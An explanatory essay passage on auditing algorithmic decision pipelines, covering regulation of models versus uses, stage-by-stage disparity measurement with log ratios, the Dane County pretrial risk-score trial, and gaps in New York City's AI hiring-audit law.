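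Keeping a model internal would prevent the public from misusing it, but the developer's staff would still decide what to use it for. They might give it research tasks or let it write code for the next model. If safety rules apply only at release, stricter rules could leave more of these decisions to staff whom customers and outside researchers can't observe. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

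The report describes a debate among employees rather than a decision by either company, so it isn't evidence that displacement has happened. Developers already use models internally before releasing them, so displacement would mean that they use a model more, or for riskier work, once they decide not to release it. Their internal logs could show whether this happens.

### Should the law limit models or their uses?

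One argument for regulating models is that only a few companies can train the most powerful ones, while millions of people and organisations use them. A rule that makes a developer remove instructions for a biological weapon covers all those users at once, so regulators don't have to find the one who would misuse the instructions. It may also be the only kind of rule that works in time if a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

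In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reply that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An email that asks someone to click on a link could be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link goes. Limits on one model also do little if users can switch to another, as the Pentagon did. A law that covers every developer would make switching harder, but people could still download models from abroad or keep using ones they already have.

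Regulating how AI is used avoids much of this problem. A law against mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whether it bought Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. A hiring law can apply to who gets the job, which a model's developer may never learn. Such rules could also cover a developer's internal use of a model it never releases.

The reply is that uses are numerous and hard to observe. New York's regulator relies on employers to say which tools the law covers. In San Francisco, officers could send a photo to another police force, and the city found out only if someone kept a record. An employer may also lack the access or skill to test a model it has bought, so it can't take full responsibility for how the model behaves.

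The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and their uses, with duties for developers of general-purpose models and for organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring. That division seems sensible. Rules on models suit dangers that vary little from user to user, while rules on uses suit decisions about jobs, benefits and policing, where the harm depends on the people around the model. But organisations should not decide for themselves whether a rule on uses applies to them. New York could require employers to register any tool that scores candidates, whatever weight they give the score, and then decide itself which tools need an audit. San Francisco could treat a search its officers request from another police force as its own, and require them to log every request.

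## How can a whole decision pipeline be evaluated?

A register of hiring tools or a log of outside searches can reveal that someone made a choice, but not how the choice affected the people at the end of the process. To find that out, an auditor has to follow people through every stage and estimate what would have happened to them without the constraint. In the benefits office, the auditor could proceed like this:

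1. Define the affected population before anyone selects from it. Here it is all 20,000 members of groups A and B, not just those whose files the staff referred.
2. List the stages and record who decides at each. The list should include the choice of model, the caseworkers' notes and the appeal, as well as the model's flag.
3. Choose the final outcomes before looking at the results. An investigation is a burden in itself, but the auditor might also count benefits wrongly stopped and errors that nobody caught.
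4. Count how many people from each group enter and leave each stage.
5. Compare the results with an estimate of what would have happened without the constraint.

Counting people at every stage often requires joining records from different organisations, as Rehavi and Starr did to follow federal cases from arrest to sentence. Estimating what would have happened otherwise is much harder, but the counts are useful even without that estimate.

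### Adding up the stages

As in the two-stage hiring example, the ratios between the groups at successive stages multiply. For the benefits office after debiasing, that gives

(12 / 8) × (25 / 25) = 1.5

It's awkward to divide a product between stages, so the auditor can take natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln(12 / 8) + ln(25 / 25) = 0.405 + 0 = 0.405

A log ratio of zero means that the same share of each group passes the stage. A positive one means that a larger share of group B does. The two benefits offices described at the start, which ended up with identical figures, look quite different over time:

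| | Referral | Model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office, before debiasing | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| First office, after | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Second office, before debiasing | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.811 |
| Second office, after | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |

In the first office, all 0.405 moved from the model to referral. In the second, it disappeared from the model and nothing replaced it. The same calculation can show partial displacement. If the first office's staff had shifted only as far as referring 9% of A and 11% of B, referral would have contributed 0.201, about half of what the model had lost.

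The auditor can add later stages in the same way. Suppose investigators stop benefits for 40% of the people they investigate from A and 44% from B. Suppose also that 75% of those decisions for A and 90% for B stand after any appeal. These two stages add 0.095 and 0.182, which brings the total to 0.683. A member of B is then almost twice as likely as a member of A to lose their benefits for good, even though the model flags both groups equally.

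This calculation works only if every file takes the same route. If caseworkers can also send a file to an investigator without a flag, the auditor has to add each group's chances by both routes before comparing the groups.

### Why the sums can't show cause

The log ratios show where a disparity arises but not why, because a change at one stage alters the mix of cases that reaches the next, as it did in New Jersey. The original example avoided this problem by assuming that the model flags 25% of whatever files the staff refer. More realistically, staff would add or drop borderline files.

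Suppose the debiased model would flag 250 of the 1,000 files that staff used to refer from each group. Staff then drop the 200 weakest A files and add 200 equally weak B files, and the model flags only 10% of such files:

| | Group A | Group B | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 10,000 people | 800 | 1,200 | 0.405 |
| Flagged, of those referred | 230 (28.75%) | 270 (22.5%) | −0.245 |
| Flagged, of the whole group | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.160 |

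The model now appears to favour group B, although it would give every file the same result as before. The staff caused the entire disparity of 0.160, but the sums give 0.405 as their share and −0.245 as the model's. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the model was correcting the staff's bias.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in June 2014. Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in MDRC's companion to its New Jersey study, compared cases from six months later with the earlier trend. They found that 40% of defendants had money bail, compared with a predicted 51%. But most of the change came from magistrates, who decide soon after the arrest, before anyone has calculated a score. After the magistrates' hearings, 57% of defendants were detained, compared with a predicted 73%. Judges, who did see the score, therefore received a different mix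 of defendants than before, so the researchers could not simply compare judges' decisions over time.

Domestic violence cases offer a partial solution because state law sends them straight to a judge, so magistrates could not have changed the mix by releasing some defendants. Judges set money bail in 51% of these cases, close to the predicted 54%, so seeing the score probably made little difference. However, the judges had already been using another risk tool, and domestic violence cases may be unusual. An auditor elsewhere could look for cases that also skip the earlier stage.

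### Showing the score in half the hearings

If chance decides which cases get a tool, the cases with and without it should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA this way. People arrested there appear before a court commissioner, who either requires cash bail or releases them on a signature bond, which costs nothing. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of the hearings.

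*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county did this. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff supplied the PSA printout only for even-numbered cases. Nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors couldn't choose which group a case went into. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the arrested person's job and family.

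Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results. Commissioners moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. For people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the decisions were:

| | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
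| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

People's later outcomes hardly changed. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The score may have been poor at distinguishing levels of risk, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Measuring only the commissioners' decisions would have made the tool look more useful than it was.

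### What would the others have done?

The researchers could not observe how someone with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem, and it affects any pipeline in which a decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how randomisation gets around part of it. The logic is easiest to follow with the 2020 paper's interim figures for 1,891 first arrests:

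| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, so behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Because of the randomisation, the groups with and without the PSA should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble was 0.7 percentage points higher with the PSA, so the share who got cash bail but didn't need it must have been 0.7 points lower. The share who got a signature bond and then got into trouble also fell, by 1.1 points. Together, these two kinds of mistake fell by just under 2 points, even though nobody knows how many there were in total.

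With this many cases, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and also found no significant improvement. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a commissioner told defendants they were high risk and this changed how they behaved.

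It is harder to say what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA automatically, because no group in the trial did so. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range of possible results, but even this range implied that following the PSA automatically would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it. This is unsurprising, because the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases without a printout, while commissioners required it in only 25%. The result doesn't contradict Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people.

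Another approach is to collect everything the official saw. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister trial in Utah in which judges decided from files without a live hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the officers' descriptions of the arrests. They could then compare people with similar files who got different decisions, assuming that nothing outside the files explained the difference.

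The Utah figures also show that one county's results may not apply to another. The PSA was harsher than the commissioners in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. The figures imply that when the PSA recommended release without bail, Utah judges still required cash bail 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the PSA and 72% of the time if they had. The trial also excluded people with certain out-of-state records because Utah's software couldn't score them.

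The benefits office could more simply check some files at random. Suppose investigators open 300 B files and find errors in 180. Nobody has checked the other 9,700 files in the group, so the total number with errors could be anywhere from 180 to 9,880. If the office checks a random 200 of the others and finds errors in 10, it can estimate that it missed about 485 files with errors, give or take 290. But 190 of the 200 people checked would have had no errors in their files, so the check should be as light as possible.

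### When one case affects the next

Trials like Dane County's usually assume that an official's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether they saw the tool in other cases. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, because people like to decide consistently. An official who sees a score in only half the cases might ignore it, or might apply what they learn from it to the other half. Either way, the trial could underestimate the effect of using the tool in every case.

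In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the algorithm only if its score has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find no effect, even though showing it in every case would have a large effect. In their other models, judges lose interest after seeing too many high-risk predictions or too many wrong ones. Raji and Liu simulated these effects with data from Dane County, but they don't show that the commissioners there behaved this way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, partly to make spillovers between cases less likely.

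To check for spillovers, the benefits office could randomly assign investigators to see the new model's flags in either 20% or 80% of their files, then choose those files at random. If the two groups respond differently to the same kind of file, one case is affecting another.

A case-by-case trial also can't detect displacement upstream. Suppose the office tosses a coin for each referred file to decide whether the old or the debiased model will score it. Caseworkers refer each file before the toss, so they can't treat the two sets of files differently. If they have started referring more B files because they dislike the new model, both sets will contain those extra files, and comparing the sets won't reveal the change. Dane County's trial has the same limitation, because the police made their arrests before anyone knew the case number.

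The office would have to randomise whole branches instead, so that some keep the old model and serve as the sister offices described earlier. If every branch must eventually switch, the office can introduce the new model in a few branches at a time, in random order, and compare them with those still waiting. This design can miss slow changes in habit, because no comparison remains once the last branch has switched.

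### Cut-offs and invented applicants

When randomisation is impossible but a score has a cut-off, evaluators can compare files just above the cut-off with files just below it. These files should be similar, so a sudden difference in how investigators treat them is probably due to the flag. Albright used a comparison like this to study bail in Kentucky. The method covers only borderline cases, and it fails if staff edit the inputs to push files over the cut-off, as a pretrial officer in Virginia described. An unusual number of files just above the cut-off would be a sign of such editing.

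An auditor could also submit pairs of invented applicants, like Agan and Starr's, at the start of the pipeline, before and after the constraint is introduced. This would show whether caseworkers refer the two files differently or write different notes about them. The test couldn't cover home visits by investigators, because the applicants don't exist. Managers would have to agree to it in advance, because false claims take up staff time and someone must stop the payments.

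All these designs need enough cases. With 200 people investigated from A and 300 from B, the benefits office can be fairly confident that the true ratio is between 1.25 and 1.79. In an office a tenth of the size, with 20 and 30 investigations, the range would be 0.85 to 2.64, which includes 1, meaning no disparity. The real uncertainty is larger if a few caseworkers make most of the referrals, since a change in one person's habits can affect hundreds of files.

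### What should the office write down?

None of this works without records, and the ones that auditors most need are often the ones that nobody keeps:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Cases that staff did not submit | A change in whom staff refer |
| Searches and prompts | Different questions about different groups |
| Edits to inputs | Attempts to change the recommendation |
| Overrides, with reasons | Who departs from the model, and for whom |
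| Escalations | Which cases get a second look |
| Tools the organisation rejected or dropped | Switching to avoid a limit |

An organisation should start keeping these records some months before it introduces a constraint. If it has already introduced one, the auditor can look for old files or lift the constraint in a few randomly chosen branches and see whether referrals change back.

Record-keeping takes time. If caseworkers spent one minute explaining each decision on whether to refer a file, 20,000 files would take about 333 hours. The office could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, which would take about 33 hours, and let software record searches and edits automatically.

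Privacy is a harder problem, because a prompt might include details of someone's illness, and comparing groups requires data on nationality or ethnicity that the office may not be allowed to collect. In the DUO case, the breakdown by migration background came from national statistics. This kind of arrangement can give the auditor totals for each group without revealing to caseworkers which group each person belongs to.

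The logs also reveal a lot about the staff, and Brayne and Christin found that staff who fear monitoring may obscure the data. Giving the detailed logs to an outside auditor but not to managers might reduce that fear, though it would also make the logs less effective at deterring abuse.

### What the law asks for

*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, surveys 75 American state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024. More than 80% of those aimed at AI discrimination regulate a system's outputs, by requiring organisations to test, audit, report or adjust them. About half of the 75 bills require some transparency, such as telling people when an employer uses AI. That may help an applicant contest a decision, but an auditor can't use it to find out whose cases never reached the model.

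New York City's hiring law shows how much an output test can miss. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) first had difficulty finding the audits. The city apparently keeps no public collection of them, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours locating 116. Some employers had also replaced old results with new ones at the same web address.

For tools that score candidates, the law requires the audit to report the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often consider only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit will report a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's.

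Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for these applicants, they calculated that the tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule. The audits cover race and sex but not characteristics such as age or disability, which is one reason Wright and colleagues prefer to call them "disparate impact audits" rather than "bias audits".

The law also requires no measurement when an employer stops using a tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers did this to avoid the audits, and that employment lawyers and AI experts warned it could lead to more bias in screening. Whether it did depends on how those employers now choose candidates, which nobody has to report. Employers may face stricter enforcement after the state comptroller's criticism, according to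 DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but the audits would still have these gaps.

### Auditing more than the model

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper by Neumann and Singh, proposes auditing how the parts of an AI system affect one another. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis, a language model writes a response, and the passing complaint ends up as a formal report. A test of the language model alone would miss the misclassification, while a test of the finished chatbot might catch the bad result without showing which part caused it.

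Neumann and Singh therefore call for methods that track data from one component to the next and test how the system behaves when its settings change. They acknowledge that publishing a system's safety instructions could help people get around them, and suggest disclosing such details selectively. Their proposal is a research agenda that they have not yet tried on a working system. It also concentrates on what happens after someone types a message, so an auditor at the benefits office would still need to know whose files the caseworkers never entered.

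Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that officials who review an AI system's outputs do so too late, because the important choices about goals and data have already been made. Santoro would set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must stop for review. Vendors would have to show how they meet these limits before they win a contract.

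Santoro's example is an imaginary city, so it isn't evidence that discretion has moved upstream in real ones. But procurement is a good stage at which to require records, because vendors often hold the logs, and a city that asks only after signing the contract may have no right to see them.

### Why test the model at all?

Testing a model on its own takes much less time and work than following people through a pipeline. Researchers can run tens of thousands of paired applications through a language model and repeat the test whenever the developer changes it. Dane County's trial began in 2017 and its final results came out in January 2024, by which time a developer might have replaced a language model several times.

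Such tests also show who should fix a problem. A developer can retrain a model that marks down applicants from group B, but it can't control whom a caseworker refers. If the law covered only final outcomes, the developer, the office and the caseworkers could each blame the others.

Fixing the model is also worthwhile even if other stages are still unfair. In the second benefits office, debiasing halved the overall log ratio even though the staff's referrals remained just as uneven. People may respond badly, which is a reason to watch them but doesn't justify keeping a biased model.

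*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) examines whether fairness constraints make predictions less accurate, as some critics object. It uses data from COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The paper found that common models made the racial bias in the data worse. It also argues that reducing this bias need not make predictions less accurate in reality, because accuracy is usually measured using rearrests, which depend on whom the police catch.

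Suppose 20% of the people in each group commit another crime, but police catch half of the offenders in group A and three quarters of those in group B. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 15%, and a model that predicts rearrest well will give group B higher scores on average. Requiring equal average scores would make the model worse at predicting rearrest but could make it better at predicting crime, which would give judges better information.

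It is uncertain how often this happens in practice because, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If true crime rates differ between groups, forcing equal scores could make the predictions worse. Their argument is also about what a model predicts, not what judges do with the prediction. A court that adopts a fairness constraint for this reason could first test it in some courtrooms and compare both the judges' decisions and the cases that police and prosecutors bring them.
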